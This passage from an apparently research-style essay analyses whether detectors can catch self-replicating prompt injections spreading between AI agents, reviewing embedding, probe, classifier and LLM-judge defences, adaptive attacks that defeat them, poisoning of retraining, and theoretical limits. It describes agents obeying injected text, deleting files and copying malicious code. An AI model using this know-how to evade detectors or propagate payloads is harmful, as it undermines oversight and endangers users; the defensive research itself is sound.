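Comparing passage by passage avoids the dilution, because the detector can match the payload directly with its source, but it needs many more comparisons. With eight passages in the draft and eight in each of ten emails, there are 8 × 80 = 640 pairs instead of ten. The arithmetic is quick, but every pair is another chance of a false alarm. If unrelated pairs each had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of passing the threshold, ten comparisons would produce a false alarm on 0.1% of harmless drafts and 640 would produce one on about 6%. Raising the threshold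 would reduce false alarms, but the detector would then miss the more heavily reworded copies.

Short passages are also harder to match reliably. Krishna and colleagues searched two million stored texts for the sources of paraphrases. Given 20 tokens, they found the source less than 25% of the time, and detection levelled off only at around 50 tokens. Searching ten emails is much easier than searching two million texts, but the meeting request in the earlier example has only 11 words.

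### The same topic without the instruction

A more basic problem is that a useful reply is supposed to be close in meaning to the email it answers. Consider three replies to "please tell your team the meeting moves to three on friday":

- "Thanks, I'll be at the team meeting on Friday at three."
- "The team meeting has moved to three on Friday."
- "Let colleagues know we now gather Friday at 3."

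All three are about the same meeting, team and time, so they would probably all score well above an unrelated email. Only the last contains a request to pass something on. That difference comes from a few words, and the cosine reduces the whole comparison of two texts to a single number.

The low score for random paragraphs from one novel is therefore only mildly reassuring, because those paragraphs share characters and a setting but don't respond to each other. A fairer test would compare ordinary replies with the emails they answer. An embedding detector would probably flag many of the requested paraphrases that DonkeyRail let through in Xiao's experiment, as well as the quotations and templates.

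To distinguish an instruction from a topic, a detector would need to know whether the text asks its reader to act, and whether the user wanted that request sent. It could partly determine this by comparing each passage of the draft with both the user's request and the old emails. A passage that closely matches an old email but is unrelated to the request would be suspicious. An attacker could evade this check by writing the payload about a subject that users often raise, which would also make the assistant more likely to retrieve it.

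*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) shows how little text can separate the two cases. It uses pairs of professional emails that differ in only one clause, which asserts authority in one version and is neutral in the other. Meta's Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2, classifiers trained to recognise injections, performed near chance at telling the versions apart across 8,400 emails, with AUCs of 0.43 and 0.59. The test was hard because neither version contained phrases the classifiers had learned to look for, such as "ignore all instructions". The classifiers also judge each email by itself instead of measuring its distance from a source. Still, the pairs suggest that two emails can have nearly identical topics but contain different requests.

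### Tracing a paraphrase to its source

In 2023, several programs were meant to recognise text written by a language model. Krishna and colleagues built DIPPER, a paraphraser with 11 billion parameters, and showed that most of these programs failed once it had reworded the text. The researchers proposed that the company running a model should store everything the model writes. To check a suspicious text, the company would search the store for the closest match and judge whether it was close enough to suggest that the model wrote the text.

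They searched in two ways. One used P-SP embeddings and cosine similarity. The other used BM25, a standard search method that ranks stored texts by the words they share with the query, giving rare words more weight. They then scored BM25's best match by its share of words in common with the query, regardless of order.

The table gives results for answers of about 300 tokens written by GPT2-XL, a small model from 2019, before and after DIPPER's heaviest rewording. The store held 3,000 answers, and the researchers set every detector to flag 1% of human-written answers to the same questions.

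| Detector | Original answers caught | Paraphrases caught |
|---|---|---|
| Watermark (a hidden statistical pattern) | 100% | 55.8% |
| DetectGPT (how probable a model finds the text) | 74.9% | 7.6% |
| OpenAI's classifier | 59.2% | 32.7% |
| Search by embeddings | 100% | 87.7% |
| Search by shared words | 100% | 97.8% |

Both searches held up much better than the other detectors, but the word search did best. The gap grew when the store contained answers to the same questions from three different models, where the embedding search caught 75.4% of the paraphrases and the word search caught 95.2%. In a store of 15 million passages, the system recovered 97.3% of paraphrases of book text and 80.4% of paraphrases of Wikipedia text, apparently also using the word search. The paper's best results come from a well-designed check for word overlap, although people often remember it as evidence for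 matching by meaning.

These results are consistent with the failures of overlap checks described earlier, because most of those checks looked for unbroken runs of words and BM25 doesn't. A 300-token answer also contains far more names and unusual terms that a paraphraser has to keep than a payload of two or three sentences does. Still, a measure that gives more weight to rare words would be worth trying on Xiao's emails before assuming that only embeddings can help.

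The harmless texts in this test were about the same questions as the stored answers, so sharing a topic wasn't enough to cause an alarm. But their writers hadn't read the model's answers, whereas an email assistant is given the emails its draft is compared with and draws on them by design.

### Repeated paraphrase

*Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) tested the retrieval system against text that DIPPER had paraphrased several times in a row. The test used 1,000 passages generated by a small model and 1,000 written by people, all based on news articles. The system caught nearly all the generated passages after one round of paraphrasing, but its accuracy fell below about 60% after five rounds.

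In a separate study of 20 passages, three people rated how much of the information each paraphrase preserved. They chose "all or most" in 70% of ratings after one round of paraphrasing and 61% after five. Over the same rounds, ratings that most of the information had been lost rose from zero to 17.5%. A model answered questions about the passages almost as accurately after five rounds (95.5% correct) as it did with the originals (97%).

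The rated passages weren't the ones used to test the retrieval system, so the figures aren't exactly comparable, but they suggest that the system missed many texts that had kept most of their content. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), a survey, leaves open whether such failures mean that the meaning was lost or that the matcher failed to detect it. For a payload, the functional test described earlier could answer this.

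A detector installed on each assistant compares a draft with the email the assistant has just read, so it only has to recognize one rewording, even on the fifth hop. If each round of paraphrasing resembles a hop, the high detection rate after one round is more relevant to that detector than the drop after five. The drop matters more to a security team that has captured one copy of a payload and wants to find its descendants in other mailboxes. The team could add each copy it finds to its collection and search again, so that each search only has to match copies one or two hops apart.

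An attacker who can see a detector's scores can evade it more effectively by keeping the paraphrase that scores lowest. When Sadasivan and colleagues did this with the five versions, the detector's accuracy fell close to 50%.

They also made the system flag innocent writers. They asked the model to paraphrase a human-written text, which put a close match into the store, and the system then flagged the human's original every time. A similar attack might work on an email detector. An outsider could send a company a paraphrase of a notice that its staff often send. If the assistant retrieved that email while drafting the usual notice, the draft would match it closely and set off an alarm. Enough false alarms could persuade the company to turn the detector off.

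### Embeddings and injected emails

More recent work applies embeddings to prompt injection directly. Sekar, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Embedding Drift Detection*, start from the opposite assumption to a copy detector's. They compare a suspicious email *x* with a clean counterpart *x*′ and treat a large difference as a warning:

$$\text{Drift}(x, x') = 1 - \cos(f(x), f(x'))$$

where *f* is the encoder. They tested this on 51,603 pairs based on LLMail-Inject, a public collection of attacks on an email assistant. Half of the pairs contained an injected email. Depending on the encoder, the method caught 82–95% of those and raised false alarms on 1.7–5.5% of the clean pairs.

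These are good figures, but the method needs a clean version of each email, and an assistant that receives a message from a stranger doesn't have one. The researchers also fine-tuned the encoders on pairs of the same kind, despite the "zero-shot" in the title. They chose a threshold meant to flag about half of all pairs, which suited a test set in which half were attacks. Almost everything in an ordinary mailbox is harmless, so the target there would have to be different.

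A defender could adapt the idea to outgoing mail by having the model write a second draft without the suspicious email in its context and comparing the two drafts. That would require an extra model run for each suspicious email. The drafts would also differ for innocent reasons, because a model rarely writes the same reply twice and the email may contain facts that the reply needs.

Encoded text was among the easiest for the drift method to catch. The method flagged 96–98% of emails in a category that covers special characters, formatting tricks and obfuscated language. A detector that looks for similarity would probably do poorly on encoded text. The embedding of encoded text is far from that of a clean email, but it may also be far from that of the same instruction in plain English. A search for close matches could therefore miss a payload that changed its encoding at each hop, even if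 a search for unusual text caught it.

The choice of encoder probably matters most for catching translated copies, as it did for the translated test questions, which only the multilingual encoder caught reliably. Sekar and colleagues group their main results by attack type, not language, so those results don't show whether the same holds for injected instructions.

*WAInjectBench* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 detectors, including a classifier trained on text embeddings, on attacks against agents that browse the web. Of its 991 hostile texts, 390 contained no explicit instruction and influenced the agent in other ways, for instance through a misleading image caption. Some detectors did moderately or very well on attacks with explicit instructions, but they largely failed on attacks without them. Zhang and colleagues saw their worm's directives turn into suggestions as agents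 rewrote them, so a payload could gradually lose its explicit instructions without anyone planning it.

### The Morris II prompt inside a model

Marinelli (2025), in *Responsible Development of Offensive AI*, reproduced the Morris II prompt with newer open models and used an encoder to embed it along with emails from the Clinton collection. The prompt's embedding was among those of the legitimate emails, close to two about Libya. Marinelli concludes that it would be hard to train a classifier to find such prompts from their embeddings.

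That conclusion may be too strong, since it rests on one prompt and one plot. A plot shows only two or three dimensions, and texts that look close there can be far apart in the full embedding. But if a payload relies on retrieval, its embedding is likely to be near those of ordinary mail, because the assistant would seldom retrieve it otherwise.

Marinelli also gave the prompt to Falcon3, a language model released in December 2024, and recorded its activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. The activations stayed flat through most of the layers, then spiked in the final block, apparently at the words of the payload. This pattern differed clearly from the one for an ordinary email.

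This suggests that a detector could examine how a model processes a text without comparing the text with anything else. But Marinelli didn't build such a detector or measure a detection rate. A role-play prompt full of unusual markers also differs from a normal email in many ways besides its intent, so the spikes could be a response to the markers.

Kale and Vishwanath (2026) show in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* how misleading such differences can be. They studied linear probes, simple classifiers that use a model's activations to estimate whether it has just processed an injected instruction. They tested agents running on six open models in a simulated bank, office, chat service and travel agency. In the usual test, the probes had AUCs between 0.97 and 1.00, but a classifier given only the position in the conversation and the lengths of the texts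 had AUCs between 0.91 and 0.98.

The researchers then compared each attack with three harmless alternatives at the same point in the conversation. The first left the injection out, the second put a harmless notice in the attack's formatting, and the third gave an everyday instruction meant for a person, such as a reminder to bring a laptop to a workshop. They also trained new probes with the first two alternatives among the harmless examples. The table shows the median share of texts flagged in applications that were included in the probes' training data.

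| What the agent had just read | Usual training | Training with matched examples |
|---|---|---|
| Attack without special formatting | 98% | 96% |
| Same material, no injection | 80% | 17% |
| Harmless notice in the attack's format | 98% | 11% |
| Harmless instruction to a person | 90% | 33% |

The new training data accounts for most of the improvement. It also solves a practical problem with the drift method. A developer needs the clean counterparts only during training, and the probe can then classify a new email without one.

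The last row comes closest to addressing the question of instruction versus topic. Even after the better training, the probes flagged a third of the harmless instructions, although they had not been trained on that kind of text. *PIShield* (2025) describes another detector based on a model's internal features and warns that it too may raise false alarms when a document contains legitimate instructions, which is common in office mail.

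Probes are less dependable in unfamiliar applications, where the retrained probes caught only 58% of attacks without special formatting at the default threshold. The usual probes caught 95% but raised far more false alarms. Defenders also need access to the model's activations, which companies that sell models over the internet generally don't give customers.

A probe doesn't need an earlier copy of a payload for comparison. It checks what each agent reads, so it could flag a payload on arrival even if every previous agent had reworded it. Kale and Vishwanath used a fixed set of attacks that didn't spread, and they didn't test attackers who write text to make the activations look harmless.

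## Can detectors that judge intent catch them?

An intent-level detector checks whether a text is written to direct its reader or to get itself passed on. Like a probe, it can work without an earlier copy of the payload to compare against. Developers already offer such detectors for prompt injection in general, but most of the evidence about them comes from attacks that don't spread.

### Three ways to judge intent

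The design that needs the least computing power is a classifier trained to recognise injected instructions. It is usually a small language model that returns a score instead of writing an answer. Developers train it on labelled examples of harmless texts and known injections until its scores separate the two groups. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) reports that Protect AI's detector, Meta's Prompt Guard and PIGuard are all trained this way. The classifier receives a single email or web page without the user's request.

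A developer can instead give a general language model the suspicious text and a yes-or-no question about it, such as whether it contains instructions for its reader. This needs no training, and the developer can change the question at any time. For self-replicating prompts, asking whether the text contains a request to pass something on would also flag a lot of ordinary mail, such as "Please tell your team the meeting moves to three on Friday." A self-replicating prompt differs because its reader is also asked to pass on the request itself, so that the next reader does the same. Asking about that would still cause some false alarms, because a manager who asks team leaders to brief their staff, and to have their staff brief others, is making the same kind of request.

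In the third design, a model also receives the user's request and checks whether an instruction in an old email, or in the assistant's draft, serves the user's task. If Anna asked for a reply that confirms a meeting, a paragraph telling Ben's assistant to add seven to a ticket number doesn't serve her task. Because the model has the request, this design could also let through the quotations and templates that DonkeyRail flagged even though users had requested them. The design becomes less useful as users delegate more. If Anna tells her assistant to deal with whatever Ben needs, almost any request in Ben's email arguably serves her task.

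Cohen and colleagues avoided a second model partly because of the extra computation. A rough calculation shows how much the three designs differ in this respect. A language model performs about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token it reads. Suppose an email has 500 tokens, the user's request has 50, and the question to the judge has 100. Suppose also that the classifier has 86 million parameters, like one version of Prompt Guard, and the judge has 8 billion.

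| Design | What it reads | Operations per email | When it runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained classifier | The email | 0.09 trillion | Once, when the email arrives |
| Language model as judge | The email and a fixed question | 9.6 trillion | Once, when the email arrives |
| Check against the user's task | The email, a question and the user's request | 10.4 trillion | For every draft that uses the email |

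The judge takes about 110 times as much compute as the classifier. A single task check takes only slightly more than the judge, but its result depends on the request, so the assistant can't store and reuse it. Checking ten retrieved emails takes about 104 trillion operations per draft. An agent with 100 billion parameters would need nearly ten times as many to read those emails, so the extra compute is modest if the judge is small. If the judge is as large as the agent, checking the emails takes more compute than reading them.

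### The case for an equally capable detector

A payload spreads only if the next agent acts on it, so that agent must be able to recover the instruction from the text and the rest of its context. A detector with the same model and context should be able to recover it too. If this argument is right, rewording, translation and encoding give the attacker no lasting advantage, because changes that hid the instruction from the detector would also hide it from the agent, and the payload would stop spreading.

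Detectors that judge intent would address the worst failures of overlap checks, such as DonkeyRail missing the encoded procedure that Xiao's agents followed. A model that can decode and carry out a procedure can presumably also detect one in an email.

A worm also gives a detector repeated chances, and the detector doesn't have to succeed every time. In the earlier branching calculation, with *k* contacts per agent and survival probability *p* per hop, a detector on every assistant that blocks a share *r* of the arriving copies makes the outbreak shrink when

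$$k\,p\,(1-r) < 1, \quad \text{or} \quad r > 1 - \frac{1}{kp}$$

With *p* = 0.9, the detector has to block 44% of copies to stop an outbreak if each agent has two contacts, and 78% if each has five. Even a mediocre detector could therefore stop some outbreaks, provided its recall stays high enough on the texts an attacker actually sends.

### Following an instruction without recognising it

The classifiers in these studies are much smaller than the agents they protect, so they may fail to translate or decode a text that the agent understands. Using a larger model doesn't fully solve the problem, though. *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025) used the agent's own model as the judge. It used 100 simulated attacks in which a text, such as a product review or an email, contained instructions for an agent to misuse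 one of its tools.

With no defence, an agent running on Vicuna-7B obeyed 56% of the attacks. When the researchers asked the same model whether the texts contained an attack, it flagged 34%. At least 22 of the 100 texts therefore worked on the model even though it didn't flag them. Llama 3 8B did better on both counts, obeying 9% and flagging 72%. Both models are small and old, and current ones may be much better judges. Still, the Vicuna result shows that a model can follow an instruction that it fails to identify as an attack, a possibility left out of the argument for equal capability.

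A detector may also lack the facts needed to judge whether an instruction is legitimate. In tests by Nasr and colleagues, one text that got past Protect AI's detector presented deleting a file as a routine step under company policy. A classifier that saw only the text could not have checked this false claim against the company's actual policies. A stricter classifier would also have flagged a lot of honest office mail.

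Giving the detector the agent's full context doesn't necessarily help. In *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, Leong (2026) studied assistants that managed files and kept notes in a memory that an attacker could write to. Leong points out that a model can't tell from a note alone whether the authority claimed in it is genuine. Many models acted without such a claim, and in one test all ten hosted models carried out a casual file-deletion request that gave a reason but claimed no authority. A detector could understand that request and still not know whether its sender had the right to make it.

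Some payloads can spread without containing a request to be copied, so a detector that looks for such a request would find nothing. The coding agents in *EVOMAL* write small tools, store them in a library, and imitate them when writing new ones. One model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, copied malicious code into a new tool in 11.1% of tasks even when the planted tool contained no request to copy it.

### When the text talks to the detector

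A language model that reads a text in order to judge it can also obey it, just as the agent can.

Known-answer detection tries to use this weakness as a test. The detector gives a model a secret key and asks it to repeat the key while ignoring the text that follows. If the model doesn't return the key, the text has evidently diverted it, and the detector flags the text. The Data Sentinel paper describes one such detector, whose model was trained against simulated attackers, and reports that it missed almost nothing.

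Choudhary and colleagues argue in *How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM* (2025) that the method has a structural flaw. The detector treats the returned key as proof that the text is harmless, but a text can let the model return the key and still redirect the agent. They wrote such a text by hand, without access to the model's internals or a computationally intensive search, and report that it reliably evaded these detectors.

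Nasr and colleagues reached the same result with a different method. They trained a language model to write attacks on Data Sentinel, rewarding it for texts that worked. The attacks had to make a target model identify spam when the user had asked it to judge the sentiment of a text, or the reverse. They got past Data Sentinel in every case, and the target model then did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as it did with no defence.

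### Attackers who respond to the defence

Zhan and colleagues assumed that an adaptive attacker has full access to both the agent and the detector. For each of their 100 attacks, a program searched for extra text that would make the agent obey without triggering the detector. The table shows how many attacks the detectors caught before and after this search.

| Detector | Agent's model | Original attacks caught | Adapted attacks caught |
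|---|---|---|---|
| Protect AI's trained classifier | Vicuna-7B | 61% | 1% |
| Protect AI's trained classifier | Llama 3 8B | 61% | 10% |
| The agent's own model, answering yes or no | Vicuna-7B | 34% | 0% |

The attacks didn't get weaker when they also had to fool a detector. The adapted attacks succeeded more than half the time against each of the eight defences the study tested. With no defence, the original attacks on Llama 3 succeeded only 9% of the time. The study didn't measure false alarms, so it doesn't show how useful the detectors would be on ordinary mail.

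Attackers may not have full access, but they can do well with less. Nasr and colleagues tested 12 defences with attacks adapted to each one. For the detectors, they had a language model repeatedly revise the attack texts, using the detector's score and verdict as feedback. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against Protect AI's detector, Prompt Guard and Google's Model Armor, and 71% of the time against PIGuard. Combining several detectors didn't solve the problem.

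The researchers also ran a competition with over 500 participants, who produced 123 successful injections against the detectors even under its strictest setting. On a selected set of scenarios and defences, the automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while the participants collectively succeeded in all of them. Automated tests can therefore underestimate what determined people would find.

Of the 12 defences, MELON comes closest to checking the agent's actions against the user's task. It runs the agent twice, once with the user's request and once with a request for a summary instead. If both runs produce the same tool call, MELON raises an alarm, on the assumption that the retrieved text caused the call. Attacks succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know about this design and 95% of the time when the attacker did.

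MELON infers the purpose of an action from the agent's behaviour. Neither Nasr and colleagues nor Zhan and colleagues tested a judge that reads the user's request and decides whether an instruction fits it, so this design may do better than the others. One reason for doubt is that attackers often defeated prompt sandwiching, a defence that repeats the user's request after the untrusted text to keep the agent on its task. They did this by presenting their own action as a necessary step in that task, and such a judge would have to assess the same kind of claim.

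Nasr and colleagues warn against ranking the defences by these figures, because the tests differed. They also think detectors are worth using, since they are easy to install and stop some unsophisticated attacks. Newer work continues to automate attacks. *IterInject* (2026) starts from 27 strategies that people used in public attack exercises. It gives a language model a structured diagnosis of its failures, which the model uses to improve its next attempt.

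### Why fixed test sets overstate robustness

Developers often test a detector on a published collection of attacks. These attacks worked against some earlier model, but they weren't written to evade the new detector, which may even have been trained on them or on similar ones. Such a test measures how many known attacks the detector catches, but an attacker needs to find only one that it misses.

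Suppose a detector catches 99% of possible wordings, and an attacker tries wordings at random. The chance that at least one gets through is about 40% after 50 attempts (1 − 0.99⁵⁰) and over 99% after 500. The wording must also work on the agent, which makes the attacker's job harder, but feedback from the detector makes finding such a wording much easier than guessing at random.

Attacks adapted to a defence can succeed far more often than standard ones. Attacks from a standard collection succeeded as little as 1% of the time against prompt sandwiching and Spotlighting, a defence that uses special markers to help the model tell trusted text from untrusted. Adapted attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. Against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, adapting the attacks raised the success rate from 2% to 96%. The same testing problem applies to detectors, though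 none of these three defences is one.

A success rate of 71% in an adaptive test means that the attacker found a working text in 71% of the cases. It doesn't mean that the detector blocks 29% of the copies of each text. If a worm spreads because agents copy one successful text exactly, the detector will probably miss nearly all of the copies and fall short of the 44% threshold from the earlier calculation.

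A fixed test can also make a system look more vulnerable than it usually is. In Leong's file-deletion tests, one attack text succeeded 40–100% of the time on the vulnerable models. With 50 different texts and 29 models, the average success rate was between 1.2% and 20.2%, depending on which deletions counted. But a low average doesn't guarantee safety. GPT-5.5 never followed the version with prominent claims of authority but followed several plainly worded versions 80–100% of the time.

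Scoring detection also requires care. The first version of Leong's paper reported that GPT-4.1-mini recognised a forged claim of authority in 98.7% of trials and nearly always deleted the files anyway. The 98.7% figure came from a keyword search that mostly matched negated phrases. When Leong repeated the test, two judges read the responses and found such recognition in at most one of 150. As with the role-play phrase in the Morris II data, the keywords measured something other than what the test was about.

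### Retraining on reworded attacks

One remedy is to retrain a detector whenever an attack gets past it. *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes Rapid Response, a system Anthropic uses as part of its safeguards against jailbreaks. When a new jailbreak evades the classifier, a language model writes paraphrases of it, and the developer retrains the classifier on them. The same approach would suit reworded payloads, since a security team could capture one copy, generate many variants and train a detector on them.

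This approach is vulnerable because the model writing the paraphrases has to read the attacker's text. Huang and colleagues planted instructions in jailbreaks that made this model produce misleading training examples. Poisoning 18 jailbreaks affected 1% of a training set of 6,000 texts. In one test, the retrained classifier flagged 95% of harmless queries that mentioned ChatGPT, but fewer than 12% of those that mentioned its competitors. Other poisoned examples made the classifier miss up to 96% of jailbreaks that included a feature the attacker had chosen.

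The experiment used jailbreaks typed by users, not injected emails. But a security team that collected self-replicating prompts would face at least the same risk, because these prompts are meant to control the output of any model that reads them.

### Two tests of defensive prompts

Two 2026 studies tested something simpler than a detector. They added a warning to the agent's own instructions and then reworded the attack. Their results look contradictory.

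In the first version of Leong's paper, a defensive prompt cut forbidden deletions by GPT-4.1-mini from 99% to 0%. Leong couldn't find the logs for that comparison, so the revised version relies instead on a later test, in which deletions fell from 100% to 1%. In a separate test, another language model reworded the attack without seeing the text of the defence, and one of its first 50 rewordings got past GPT-4.1-mini's strongest defensive prompt completely.

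The warning in *EVOMAL* held up much better. An attack that renamed the terms mentioned in the warning succeeded in 34.6% of tasks without the warning and 1.3% with it. The warning evidently didn't depend on those exact names, but it did need a clear instruction to refuse the suspicious boilerplate. General advice to be careful, without that instruction, left the original attack's success rate at about 30%.

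Much of the difference may come from how hard the attackers tried. Leong's attacker tested many rewordings and could keep the best, while *EVOMAL* used a handful of variants that the researchers had written in advance. The models also differed, and a similar search against Claude Sonnet 5 found no successful attack in 900 queries. Leong's evidence is also less reliable, because it comes from a single author who has withdrawn several earlier claims and hasn't released the data. I think the two results together suggest that a specific warning can still work after some rewording of the attack, but I wouldn't assume that it would work against a determined search.

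### A payload that must evade and replicate

Nasr, Zhan, Choudhary and Leong tested payloads that had to get past a defence and make one agent act, but didn't have to make it write a new working copy. *EVOMAL* did require replication, and it adapted its attacks to the warning and to some simple code filters. It also tested Prompt Guard and Llama Guard, a classifier for harmful content, but didn't adapt the attacks to either. So none of these studies tested an intent-level detector against an adaptive attack that also had to replicate.

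The classifiers still did badly. The table compares their results on the eight tools the researchers planted and the infected tools the agents then wrote.

| Classifier | Planted tools caught | False alarms on library tools | Agents' infected copies caught | False alarms on agents' clean tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard, 86 million parameters | 100% | 47% | 11% | 43% |
| Llama Guard 3, 8 billion | 25% | 1% | 2% | 7% |

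Both classifiers flagged clean agent-written tools more often than infected ones. They were designed mainly for ordinary text and conversations, so code was probably a hard test. But Prompt Guard's fall from 100% to 11% is striking because the agents' own rewriting caused it, without anyone trying to evade the classifier.

An attacker who does try to evade a detector needs a first text that gets past it, makes the agent act and, unlike a single injection, leads the agent to write a copy that can do the same. The attacker can tune the first text against the detector, but the agents write the later ones, and their rewording could push some copies back above the alarm threshold. In the earlier calculation with two contacts per agent, the outbreak would shrink if this happened to more than 44% of copies.

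Many of the texts in Zhan and colleagues' tests included strings of apparent gibberish, which an agent would probably lose when it reworded the message. If the agent copied a string exactly, an overlap check could match it. This protection is incomplete, because the researchers also defeated a defence that paraphrased each text before the agent read it. An attack can therefore survive one rewording by a known model, but surviving many rewordings by unfamiliar models should be much harder.

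*EVOMAL* gives some direct evidence of the trade-off. One of its defences was a filter that searched new tools for a known pattern in the malicious code. The researchers changed the planted tools in three ways to evade it and ran each version on 153 tasks.

| Change | Tasks that added an infected tool to the library | Tasks in which the payload ran |
|---|---|---|
| None, with no filter | 41.8% | 40.5% |
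| New name for the malicious function | 38.6% | 37.3% |
| Encoded web address | 33.3% | 0% |
| Malicious code merged into the tool's main code | 11.1% | 7.2% |

Renaming a function barely reduced the attack's spread. Encoding the address produced copies that evaded the filter but no longer worked. Merging the code reduced spread mainly because the agent rarely reproduced it. The agent wrote 22 infected tools, down from 64 in the original test, and the filter caught five of the 22.

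A disguise aimed at a task check did even worse. When the researchers made the data theft look necessary for the user's task, the agent copied the payload in only 6.5% of tasks, although no defence was in place. Stronger claims that the code was required didn't help the attacker either, and in one group of tasks they lowered the infection rate from 50.0% to 40.6%.

These figures come from program code and mostly from one model, so the results may differ for emails. An attacker may also be able to avoid the trade-off by sending only a link to the payload, as Zhang and colleagues did. An intent-level detector would then have little to judge unless it also read the linked content.

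## Is there a limit in principle to such detection?

The detectors tested so far failed for reasons such as a crude similarity measure or a model that was too small, and better designs might fix some of these failures. But several mathematical arguments describe failures that no design can fix. The oldest is about computer viruses, and the others come from work on language models since 2023. All of them depend on assumptions, and self-replicating prompts fit some of those assumptions much better than others.

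### Viruses that no program can detect without error

Fred Cohen (not the Cohen of the Morris II study) began the formal study of viruses in the 1980s. In *Computer Viruses* (1987), he defined a virus as a program that infects other programs by inserting "a possibly evolved copy of itself". Unlike the Morris II formula, this definition includes copies that change.

*Cure of Computer Viruses* (1984) proved that no program can recognise every virus without error. Suppose a perfect detector, *D*, exists. A program could then run *D* on its own code and infect another file only if *D* returns "not a virus". If *D* returns "virus", the program does nothing, so it isn't a virus. If *D* returns "not a virus", the program infects a file, so it is one. *D* is wrong either way, so a perfect detector can't exist. Any real detector must miss some virus, flag some harmless program, or sometimes run forever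 without an answer.

Cohen used the same trick on two evolved forms of one virus. Both forms run a supposedly perfect equivalence checker on the pair. If it finds them equivalent, one prints 1 and the other prints 0. If it finds them different, neither prints anything, so they behave identically. The checker is wrong either way, so no program can decide in every case whether two forms do the same thing, which is what a defender wants to know about a reworded payload.

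In *An Undetectable Computer Virus* (2000), Chess and White described a virus that no detector can identify without error. Cohen had shown only that every detector gets some virus wrong, and he thought that any particular virus could still be detected by a scheme designed for it. Chess and White's virus has a replaceable section. Each copy runs that section on the copy's own code and stops if the result is "true". Otherwise, it puts a random program into the section and spreads. For any detector, one possible copy carries that detector in its replaceable section, and the detector is wrong about that copy for the reason Cohen gave.

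This limit has little practical effect. Chess and White point out that nobody would mind if a scanner flagged a copy that happens to stop without spreading. A scanner could flag every program built like this virus, and the programs it wrongly flagged would be ones that no user has.

### What changes when the context is finite

Cohen's proof is about programs with unlimited time and memory, but a language model reads and writes a limited number of tokens. If messages have 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible messages, and a table with the right answer for each would be a perfect detector. Nobody could build the table, but it exists in principle, so Cohen's proof does not rule out a perfect detector for these messages.

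According to *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026), if a model can produce any finite text, an error-free filter exists only when some algorithm can decide whether a text breaks the rule. Without such an algorithm, every filter misjudges infinitely many texts. If the outputs have a maximum length, an error-free filter exists in theory. Evans makes a similar point in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* (2017). Real computers have finite memory, so a simulation must eventually stop or repeat itself, but waiting for that could take an impractically long time.

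A defender can use the functional test described earlier, without the table, to check whether a text is a functional copy. The test always finishes because each agent in the chain writes a limited amount. Running a two-agent chain 100 times takes about 200 model calls and estimates the success rate with a standard error of at most five percentage points. That is too expensive to do for every draft, and the result might not hold for a recipient with a different model, but Cohen's proof doesn't make either problem insoluble.

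His contradiction would also be awkward to write as a prompt. The text would have to make an agent run the detector on that same text and then do the opposite of what the detector predicted. A model can't reliably reproduce a detector's billions of calculations while drafting a reply. An agent that could call the detector as a tool might be able to follow the instructions, but a message asking it to do so would be suspicious whether or not it spread.

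The old impossibility results matter more for agents that write and run code, like those in *EVOMAL*. Rice's theorem (1953) extends the impossibility to almost any question about what a program computes. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) applies the theorem to filters for model outputs that contain programs.

Limiting a program's length doesn't necessarily make detection easy. The computer scientist Diomidis Spinellis described a virus of limited length built around a logical formula. Each generation tries one combination of true and false values and records whether any combination so far has satisfied the formula. To decide whether a copy marked "satisfied" could really descend from the original, a detector has to work out whether the formula can be satisfied. No known method is fast for every formula, and with 50 variables there are about 10¹⁵ combinations. A detector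 that flagged any program of this form would finish quickly, but it would raise some false alarms on copies that the virus could never produce.

### Codes that the writer and reader share

Glukhov and colleagues also give an argument that applies when texts have a maximum length. They consider a filter that blocks outputs by meaning. They reason that if a text is forbidden, any encoded version the reader can decode should be forbidden too. They also assume that the model can apply any code a user describes.

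Suppose a user and a model have agreed that "Thanks, see you on Friday" stands for some forbidden instruction. The filter receives only a polite reply. Since a code can match any forbidden text with any permitted one, every harmless-looking output might encode a forbidden one. A filter without information about which codes the reader has must therefore block everything or nothing.

The conclusion is so broad because the proof treats a possible disguise as a real one. A practical filter can take into account the probability of a disguise, which is very low for most polite replies.

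Self-replicating prompts also don't fit the assumptions well. A payload typically reaches the assistant of someone who has never dealt with the attacker, so the attacker and the assistant share no private code. The message has to use a public code, such as Base64, or explain its own, and a detector can read the explanation too. The argument applies better to agents that share files or a memory, because an earlier message could have introduced the code. Even then, Glukhov and colleagues say their strict result doesn't cover a filter that examines inputs and outputs together.

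Such a filter would still have trouble with mosaic prompts, where a user obtains permitted pieces in separate conversations and puts them together afterwards. This works even if the filter allows only two different replies. One reply can stand for 0 and the other for 1, so a text of 100 characters, at eight bits each, would take 800 replies. With a worm, however, the next agent has to assemble the pieces, and it would need all of them in its context at once. This is already difficult for a payload in two parts.

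### Filters with less computing power than the model

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, studied filters that are much faster than the model they protect. Their proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to create but slow to solve. The standard version asks for

$$r^{(2^t)} \bmod n$$

The solver starts with *r* and squares it *t* times, keeping only the remainder after division by *n* each time. With *r* = 2, *n* = 77 and *t* = 10, the remainders are 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16.

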